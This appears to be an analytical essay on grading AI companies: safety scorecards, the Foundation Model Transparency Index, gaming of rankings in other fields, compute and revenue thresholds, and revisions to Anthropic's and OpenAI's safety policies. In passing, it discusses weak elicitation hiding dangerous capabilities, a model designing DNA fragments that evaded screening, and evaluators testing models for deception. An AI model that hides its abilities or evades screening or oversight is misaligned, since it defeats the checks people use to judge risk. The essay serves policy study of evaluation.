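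AI Lab Watch covers a wider range of conduct but was mostly the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. It gives companies percentage scores for what they do to avert extreme risks, and he last updated it in September 2025. When he announced a new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help visitors find where companies differ most, which pages of prose would not.

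Another reader liked the breakdown of each company's position but wanted the percentages removed, and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The percentage of test items passed has a clear meaning, but a company that scores 40% on such a scorecard isn't twice as safe as one that scores 20%. The Institute's letter grades are clearer because the grading sheets define each one in words. Its overall scores lack this clarity, because calculating an average such as 2.66 means counting the step from F to D as equal to the step from B to A, and letting a good record on disclosure make up for having no plan to control very advanced AI.

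Some readers of an earlier version of AI Lab Watch thought it gave too many points for voluntary promises, which companies can break. Others objected that it required particular safeguards, such as keeping a model's weights private, even for models too weak to need them. Stein-Perlman accepted some of this criticism. The second complaint applies to any checklist, because a company may have a good reason not to meet a requirement, and a rater who accepts such reasons has to rely on judgement again.

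### Why raters disagree

Investors have had this problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and split their disagreement into differences in which qualities they include (scope), how they assess the same quality (measurement), and how much each quality counts (weight).

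Suppose two people grade an AI company out of 4. The first looks at policy (4) and testing (2) and averages them to get 3.0. The second gives policy a 4 and testing a 1, adds culture with a 1, and lets policy count for half. One can get from the first grade to the second in steps:

1. Changing the testing grade from 2 to 1 lowers the average to 2.5 (measurement).
2. Adding culture as a third equal part lowers it to 2.0 (scope).
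3. Letting policy count for half raises it back to 2.5 (weight).

Each of the three changes moved the grade by half a point, but two of them cancelled out, so the final grades differ by only half a point. Similar totals can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. Making the changes in another order would divide the difference among them differently.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence among the ESG agencies, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. So people who argue about weights, the easiest part of a rating to see and criticise, may miss most of the problem. The top three in the AI Safety Index also keep their order under different weights. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher on individual qualities. The Institute's reviewers could show the same effect, because they know which company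 they are grading and may grade it in several domains.

AI raters differ in what they cover. SaferAI leaves out conduct, AI Lab Watch concentrates on extreme risks, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only what companies disclose. The AI Safety Index also includes privacy, watermarks and military contracts. La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* reports that Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that examines six practices such as containing and monitoring models, placed Meta below xAI, the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index. Without both raters' detailed scores, it is impossible to say how much of this disagreement comes from looking at different things and how much from judging the same things differently.

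Raters may agree partly because they use the same evidence. The Index takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though the Institute's reviewers do all the scoring. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, those reviewers may never have seen it. For technical safety research, the Index uses Stein-Perlman's list of publications and adds later papers and companies that he did not cover. If the Index and AI Lab Watch both rate a company highly for its safety research, they may be relying on the same list of papers. The overlap is limited to one domain and part of another, so most of the Index doesn't depend on the other two projects.

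## Whether grading changes what companies do

Most people who grade AI companies in public hope to improve them as well as describe them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), for instance, set out to encourage developers to share more information. The argument for public grading has four premises:

- Companies care about their grade.
- They can raise it.
- The cheapest way to raise it is to improve the conduct it stands for.
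- The improvement lasts.

Public grades for AI companies are only a few years old, so some of the best evidence on these premises comes from other fields.

### Law schools

The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools every year. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed well over a hundred deans, administrators and professors about the rankings' effects. The schools cared about their rank because applicants used it to choose between them.

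At the time, 40% of the ranking depended on a school's reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25% on how selective it was, 20% on how its graduates fared and 15% on its resources. Schools could raise several of these numbers without improving their teaching. Some moved applicants with low entrance test scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count. If a school's entrants have scores spread evenly between 150 and 170, their median is 160. Moving the lowest fifth into a part-time programme raises the full-time median to 162, although the school still teaches the same people. Some schools also hired their own unemployed graduates temporarily so that they would count as employed.

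Many of the people who filled in the reputation survey probably relied on earlier rankings, because few people know much about more than a hundred law schools. A school that improved could therefore wait years for its reputation score to rise.

### Surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon, with the figures adjusted for how ill the patients had been. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) reports that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

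*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) came to a much less favourable conclusion. They used older patients' records from 1987 to 1994 to compare the changes in these two states with those in states that published nothing. They followed all heart attack patients, not just those who had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom they operate on.

After publication began, patients going into bypass surgery in the two states became healthier on average, relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons were avoiding the sickest. Patients and hospitals were also better matched. But overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

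Adjusting for illness removes the incentive to avoid sick patients only if the adjustment is accurate. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill ones, each with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of them die. If the state's formula puts the risk for the very ill at only 8%, it predicts 2.6 deaths, and the surgeon looks worse than expected because the average number of deaths is 8% above the prediction. By turning away the 10 very ill patients, the surgeon would match the prediction on average without operating any better.

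### Face recognition

Audits of face recognition software offer better support for public grading. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems and added Amazon's and Kairos's. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the first three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those of the first three a year earlier.

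Raji and Buolamwini reported that the three companies improved most for darker-skinned women, cutting their error rates for this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. If the whole industry had been getting better, these two should have improved as well, so the publicity probably made a difference.

The companies couldn't choose which faces the auditors used, so they couldn't avoid hard cases, the equivalent of turning away sick patients. But both audits used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

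### The Transparency Index and its first rise

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models used to build other products. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, such as how much data it used for training or who tested the model before release, and award a point for each yes.

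| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that some AI companies respond to being graded. Bommasani and colleagues kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to write reports answering them. On average, a company disclosed new information on 16.6 questions, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been about 44.

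The remaining seven-point rise may partly reflect better information-gathering. In 2023 the researchers had to find everything themselves, and such searches miss things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) later used an AI agent alongside the researchers' own search to gather information on six companies. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company.

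Having been graded before made little difference, unlike in the face recognition audits. The six companies new to the Index in 2024 scored only one point less on average than the eight that had been in it before. The request for a report may have mattered more than the earlier grade. The comparison also depends on which companies agreed to write one, since 5 of the 19 contacted did not take part, including Cohere and Inflection, which the Index had graded in 2023.

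Companies can raise their scores by working on them. In 2025, when they could respond to draft scores, the average rose by 9.7 points. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the sample answers the researchers supplied. Following a format isn't gaming if the answers contain the requested information, as IBM's did. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the data.

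But companies often chose the disclosures that were easiest to make. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their models' risks, while only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm and only four for evaluating deliberate misuse. Some companies told the researchers they feared lawsuits or losing trade secrets. Others didn't have the information, or needed approval from lawyers, engineers and executives before they could release it.

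### How much of the fall was real

Between 2024 and 2025, the average fell from 57.9 to 40.7, or by about 17 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a decline in transparency, though it mentions that the criteria had changed. So had the companies. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their individual scores make it possible to divide the fall into three parts:

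1. Five companies from 2024 were no longer in the Index. Without them, the 2024 average would have been 55.3, which is 2.6 points lower.
2. The nine remaining companies fell from 55.3 to 49.2, or by 6.1 points.
3. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall average down by another 8.5 points, to 40.7.

About 11 of the 17 points come from grading different companies, so only the other six could reflect a change in what companies disclosed.

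Even those six points are hard to interpret, because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging earlier questions. Several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, because a company could now earn some points by explaining that it lacked the information and naming who had it.

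Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, so the researchers wrote them. The researchers' reports scored about half as high on average as the companies' reports, partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders can't find. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by only 1.9 points, because large gains by IBM (31 points) and Writer (16 points) offset most of the declines at the other five.

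Specific disclosures that companies stopped making are firmer evidence than the averages. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft as the provider of its computing power and AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score dropped from 60 to 31. Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18, partly because the researchers graded a closed model in 2025 instead of a downloadable one.

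These cases are evidence against the premise that improvements last, but the six companies in all three editions still scored about seven points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, even though the questions were mostly stricter. Their ranking changed almost completely. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

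### Do leading labs only avoid low scores?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46 on an index where scores ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies try to avoid particularly low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If they are right, public grading can move a company off the bottom of the rankings but not much past the middle.

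The scores are compatible with this suggestion but don't establish it. A company that ignored the Index and published only what its customers and lawyers wanted might also end up in the middle. The five companies also all have the staff to write detailed policies for users, which earn points, but are secretive about training data, where disclosure could help a competitor or somebody suing over copyright. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Meta's 29-point fall doesn't look like the result of an effort to protect its rank, and xAI, another leading developer, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score.

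Customers may influence companies more than rank does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 edition because customers had asked about transparency. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how transparent the developer is.

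The comparison isn't entirely fair to the leading labs, because they probably have more to lose from disclosure. IBM, which scored 95, estimated that its model cost $10 million to build. Publishing how it built that model gives away less than publishing the methods behind one of the most capable models in the world.

### Who answers the safety survey

Participation in the AI Safety Index survey is a second sign of whether companies care. In December 2025, Cumming announced that five leading companies, out of eight, had taken part "for the first time" (Fortune, 2025). This probably means that the number had never reached five before, not that all five were new. When xAI didn't answer in 2026, the Future of Life Institute noted that this was the company's first failure to do so since the first edition, so xAI must have answered in December.

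In 2026, five of nine companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Mistral, which was new to the Index, did not answer, so the number of answers among the eight companies in both editions stayed at five. xAI stopped answering, and at least one other company started.

Since answering counts towards the grade, a company's decision to answer is weak evidence that it cares about its grade. xAI may have stopped answering because it thought the grade wasn't worth the trouble, because it disliked the D it got in December, or because nobody had time. Companies' public reactions are not much more informative. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) asked about the December grades, Google DeepMind sent a general statement about its work on safety, xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other six did not immediately respond.

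Whether a company takes part is also a poor guide to how open it is. Meta wrote reports for the Transparency Index in 2024 and 2025 and answered the safety survey in 2026, yet its transparency score halved. Anthropic did not write a report in 2025 but still had the highest score of the five Frontier Model Forum members.

### From disclosure to safety

A company can earn points in the Transparency Index whatever its disclosures reveal. IBM published its risk test results, including a score of 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. It would have earned the same point with 0.37. OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate.

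Disclosure can still lead to safer practice. A company that wants to publish test results has to run the tests, and its staff can use a poor grade to argue for changes. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, which graded 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. After interviewing people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Wan and colleagues report that some AI companies set up internal processes to prepare their answers for the 2024 Transparency Index. Both findings support the premise that companies care about their grades, but neither shows that a product became safer.

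The evidence that grading improves safety practices is mixed. Several companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union may explain this better than the grades do. Over the same period, despite repeated grading, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. They might have retreated further without grading, but nobody can check because no similar group of leading companies went ungraded.

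Researchers could get around this by randomising which practices they publish instead of which companies they grade. Suppose assessors with access to internal records at nine companies check 40 safety practices at each, such as whether staff finish their tests before a release and how quickly they fix reported flaws. For each company, the assessors choose 20 practices at random and announce that they will publish the results for these but keep the rest confidential. A year later, they check all 40 again.

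If 45% of the published practices have improved, compared with 30% of the confidential ones, the difference is 15 percentage points. With 180 results in each group, its standard error is about 5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The real uncertainty would be larger, because practices at the same company tend to improve or decline together.

A company could also produce this difference by moving staff from the confidential practices to the published ones, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work would predict. The researchers would therefore need to check whether the confidential practices had declined from earlier years. They would also need evidence that better practices reduce harm, such as surprise tests of the companies' models or the number of serious incidents per million users. To find out whether the improvement lasts, they could stop publishing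 some of the results after two years and see whether those practices decline.

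## Measurements that trigger legal or company duties

Public grading works only if companies care about their reputation. Laws and company policies can go further by requiring a developer to add safeguards, publish documents or delay a release once a model or company passes a set level, called a threshold. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would trigger these requirements, the developer may prefer a low one.

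### Getting a low score

The easiest way for testers to get a low score is to make little effort to bring out a model's best performance. This effort, called elicitation, can include giving the model good tools, more time, several attempts or extra training on similar tasks. Weak elicitation lowers the score without making the model any less dangerous, so it is the main way of gaming these tests. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two memory settings, and a tester who wanted a low score could have left them unchanged.

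The score also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack in 5% of its attempts. A tester who counts single attempts reports 5%, but an attacker who can try 20 times and check each result has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Refusals can also hide an ability. A model that declines to answer questions about weapons scores low, even though someone who gets around the refusals can get the answers. Testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse.

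Outsiders can rarely tell weak elicitation from a weak model. A model that succeeds can do the task, but when one fails, the tester may have given up too early. A company can reduce this doubt by committing to a minimum elicitation effort. Anthropic once did so in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first version, from 2023, included specifics such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold.

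In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to set a precise buffer. The general rule may well require more than 1%, but an outsider could check a 1% figure much more easily than whether Anthropic tried as hard as an attacker would.

In the same revision, Anthropic allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had made its teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about that revision, says that pre-release tests cost money and delay the release, which gives companies a reason to rush them. A rushed test can produce a misleadingly low score even if nobody intended it.

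### Training compute and revenue

Lawmakers can avoid the elicitation problem by using quantities that don't depend on a test. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a revenue threshold.

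Laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × 5×10¹¹ × 3×10¹³ = 9×10²⁵ calculations, which is nine times the EU's threshold and just below California's. The developer can calculate this before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

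The connection between compute and capability weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.1×10²⁵ in two years. The later model would be just as capable but far below California's threshold. A developer with poor methods can also cross the threshold with a mediocre model. Neither law counts the compute a model uses while answering, although models often do better when they reason for longer.

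The AI Act provides ways to correct such errors. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that it poses none. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make its case first.

Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and, more loosely, for how many people its products reach. It is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors but no sales could train a very capable model and stay below the threshold. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company may also take on the heavier duties a year late.

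Revenue is hard to game because a company would have to earn less to stay under a threshold. Suppose the duties apply above $500 million in annual sales and cost $5 million a year. A company heading for $501 million might postpone $2 million in sales until January, but a company with $2 billion in sales would not give up three quarters of its sales to avoid the duties.

### Was GPT-5 an attempt to avoid regulation?

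Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Every earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. GPT-5 was still more capable than GPT-4.5, so a regulator who judged capability by training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The change has a good technical explanation, although avoidance would look the same. Epoch AI attributes it to OpenAI's decision to do more post-training, on a smaller model. Post-training is the stage in which a model that has already learned from large amounts of text learns to solve tasks and follow instructions. Suppose a large model takes 20 units of compute for initial training and 1 for post-training, while a small one takes 5 for each. If post-training brings more improvement per unit, the small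 model may be better despite using less than half as much compute.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to change its approach. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A company in that position would change its approach whether or not any legal duties depended on compute.

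The timing is further evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to avoid California's law, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the governor signed SB 53 in late September. However, OpenAI could have anticipated the law, since an earlier California bill with the same limit had failed in 2024. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, which a company trying to stay below a legal limit would avoid.

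One model can't show whether developers are deliberately staying below a compute threshold, but a larger number could. If they were, many models would fall just below the threshold and few just above it. A change in technique would shift the amount of compute used regardless of where the legal threshold is. The motive matters if regulators want to punish avoidance, but an honest change in technique makes compute just as unreliable for identifying dangerous models.

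### Who has to prove what

Companies mostly base their own thresholds on capability, and capability tests are often inconclusive. The outcome then depends on what the company has to do when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber capabilities. As OpenAI defined them in 2025, "High" covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. "Critical" covers, among others, models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, so it tightened its controls and paused internal work that did not meet them. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

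The burden of proof also affects how thoroughly a developer wants to test. Suppose half of all models like this one are dangerous. A weak test exposes 60% of the dangerous ones, a thorough test exposes 95%, and neither flags a safe model.

| | Weak test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test finds no danger | 70% | 52.5% |
| Chance that such a model is dangerous anyway | 29% | 4.8% |
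| Chance of avoiding duties if they apply only once a test exposes danger | 70% | 52.5% |
| Chance of avoiding duties if they apply until the remaining risk is below 5% | 0% | 52.5% |

If duties apply only once a system is shown to be dangerous, a developer does better with a weak test, which is less likely to find danger. Only a thorough test can help the developer if the duties apply until danger has been ruled out. This assumes that whoever applies the rule knows how thorough the test was. A developer who can pass off a weak test as a thorough one gains under both rules.

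### Rewording a threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

Anthropic acts on mixed evidence when it applies its CB-1 threshold. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, scored 0.77 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, where 0.80 marks notable capability. It scored 0.47 on a set of virology questions, more than twice the experts' average of 0.221. It also designed DNA fragments that evaded gene-synthesis companies' screening for seven of ten pathogens. Anthropic applied filters and other safeguards that it considers at least as strong as those it has used for this threshold before.

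On CB-2, Anthropic relies more on its best judgement. It had decided that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, fell short because it was weak in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. Since Opus 4.8 was weaker overall, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. This is reasonable for a weaker model, but any mistake in assessing Mythos Preview carries over to Opus 4.8.

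Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 in May 2026. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the new wording.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must be able to do | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
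| Potential harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

The new wording lowers the amount of harm needed to reach the threshold, but it also requires a model to replace a specialist and not just help. The second change mattered two weeks later, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not reach CB-2. Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. Under the February wording, significant help could have been enough if the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19.

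Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. It says that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold also work for the new one. But this would be equally true if Anthropic had raised the threshold, because a model that falls short of the old threshold also falls short of a higher one. The concern is about models that would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and Anthropic's assurance doesn't cover those.

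Still, it is unclear what Anthropic gained, beyond not having to announce that the model had reached CB-2. It released the model to the general public only as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters for biology, and limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Its plan for CB-2 requires little more than that. The plan calls for protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, covering a wider range of uses, and for advice to policymakers. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

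The threshold for automating AI research has moved further. In 2024 a model would have reached it by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI development. In February 2026 the model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July the threshold would be reached if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled its pace, plausibly in large part because of automation.

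Under the second of these tests, a model can do a lot of research without reaching the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to a third of last year's pace without AI tools, and the tools triple it. The overall pace is unchanged, so the test is not met, although AI tools account for two thirds of the progress. Anthropic chose this deliberately because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a constant pace may just continue without accelerating. This corrects the test if the danger to be measured is runaway acceleration, but it also removes a useful warning sign of how far a company already depends on its models for research.

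Moving a threshold is a correction if the new one tracks the danger better, and closer to gaming if it mainly spares the developer a duty. The timing of the change can help distinguish the two. In May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, it decided that their security measures need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that misuse by many people who get around a model's filters is a bigger danger than theft by a few employees, which is plausible. But a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, even if the reason is good.

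Some of Anthropic's changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A company that changes a threshold could address some of the suspicion by reporting for a while whether each new model crosses the old threshold as well as the new one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

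Until February 2026 Anthropic had a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this with a set of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because stronger models came out before such studies could finish.
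- It had hoped that dangerous results would persuade governments to act, but governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher safety requirements. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The argument for these is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

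Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have.

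Both promises require evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information. If there are five competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting it about all five. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to one.

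People disagree about how firm a promise Anthropic broke. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken, and that some now see no value in any company's safety pledges. According to Axios, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index described this and similar retreats by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving the goalposts".

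Dropping the pledge to pause is different from rewording a threshold, because it changes what the company must do after a measurement but not the measurement itself. Anthropic says it could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Dropping the pledge openly is more honest than that. It may also make testing more honest, since a company that doesn't have to stop at a threshold has less to lose by finding that it has crossed one. But the tests are then less able to prevent harm, because crossing a threshold no longer forces a pause.

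### The case against evaluation without consequences

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that tests without binding consequences do more harm than good. Their targets are outside evaluators such as METR, the UK's AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. The argument has five premises:

1. Tests for dangerous abilities reduce risk only if a bad result stops somebody from building or releasing the model.
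2. No law requires this, and no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to hold back a model.
3. Evaluation attracts money and talented people who could otherwise campaign for such a law.
4. It puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so developers should have to show that their work is safe. Instead, they carry on until an evaluator shows that a particular model is dangerous.
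5. Evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide whether and when they get access to a model and what they may publish, and staff move between the two.

The campaigners conclude that evaluators mostly provide developers with good publicity, and that people take their silence about extinction as reassurance.

The usual reply to the second premise is only partly convincing. People who make it point out that laws exist in the EU, California, New York and South Korea, among others, and credit evaluators with helping to bring them about. Anthropic describes the rules in California, New York and the EU as beginning to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is much less than a ban on dangerous models. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

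Test results can also have consequences when no law requires them. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of a threshold it had set itself, and Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against weapons misuse. So the first premise is also too strong, because a test can lead to better safeguards without stopping a release. But these companies chose their own rules and can change them, as Anthropic did.

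Defenders respond to the third premise that lawmakers find it hard to require a test nobody knows how to run, so evaluators are preparing for stricter laws. American drug regulation also grew in stages. In 1938 Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required evidence that they worked, each time after a public disaster. Neither side has shown whether evaluation takes resources away from campaigning or makes it more effective.

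Defenders point out that evaluators didn't decide who bears the burden of proof. In most countries a product is legal until lawmakers restrict it, so somebody has to persuade them that it is dangerous. The campaigners' point still matters when people interpret results. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability hasn't shown that a model is safe, and a developer who advertises the result as proof of safety is misusing it.

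The fifth premise is the hardest to answer. Defenders say that few people have the expertise, and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee. That explains why staff move back and forth, but it doesn't make evaluators less dependent on companies for access. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school was able to get the clause removed in last-minute negotiations because the seller wanted its business. An evaluator who asks for access to an unreleased model usually has much less to offer the developer.

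## Test designs that make gaming less profitable

Evaluators choose which tasks to set, how much to reveal about them and how to report the results, though they often have little say over when they get access to a model. These choices affect how much a developer can gain by gaming the test.

| Design | Gaming it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a hidden pool of tasks | Training only for the kinds of task in the test | Noisier scores, and tasks that outsiders can't check |
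| The Ladder, a rule for limiting feedback | Tuning submissions to a leaderboard's scores | Small real improvements don't show |
| Regular new tasks | Memorising answers | Constant work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Several measures at once | Raising one measure at the expense of the rest | More tests to run and weights to choose |
| Human review of some runs | Passing the checks with bad or dishonest work | Reviewers' time and disagreements |

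### Why a published test neglects untested abilities

Evaluators have long kept tests secret to stop people from memorising the answers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that secrecy can also lead developers to train for abilities that the evaluator doesn't know how to test.

They model testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Some finite set of tasks matters to society, and each task has a weight for how much it matters. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. The developer also knows only some, but perhaps more than the evaluator. The game has three steps:

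1. The evaluator announces how it will pick tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer, knowing these rules, chooses a model.
3. The evaluator runs the test. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants good average performance on all the tasks that matter, including those it doesn't know.

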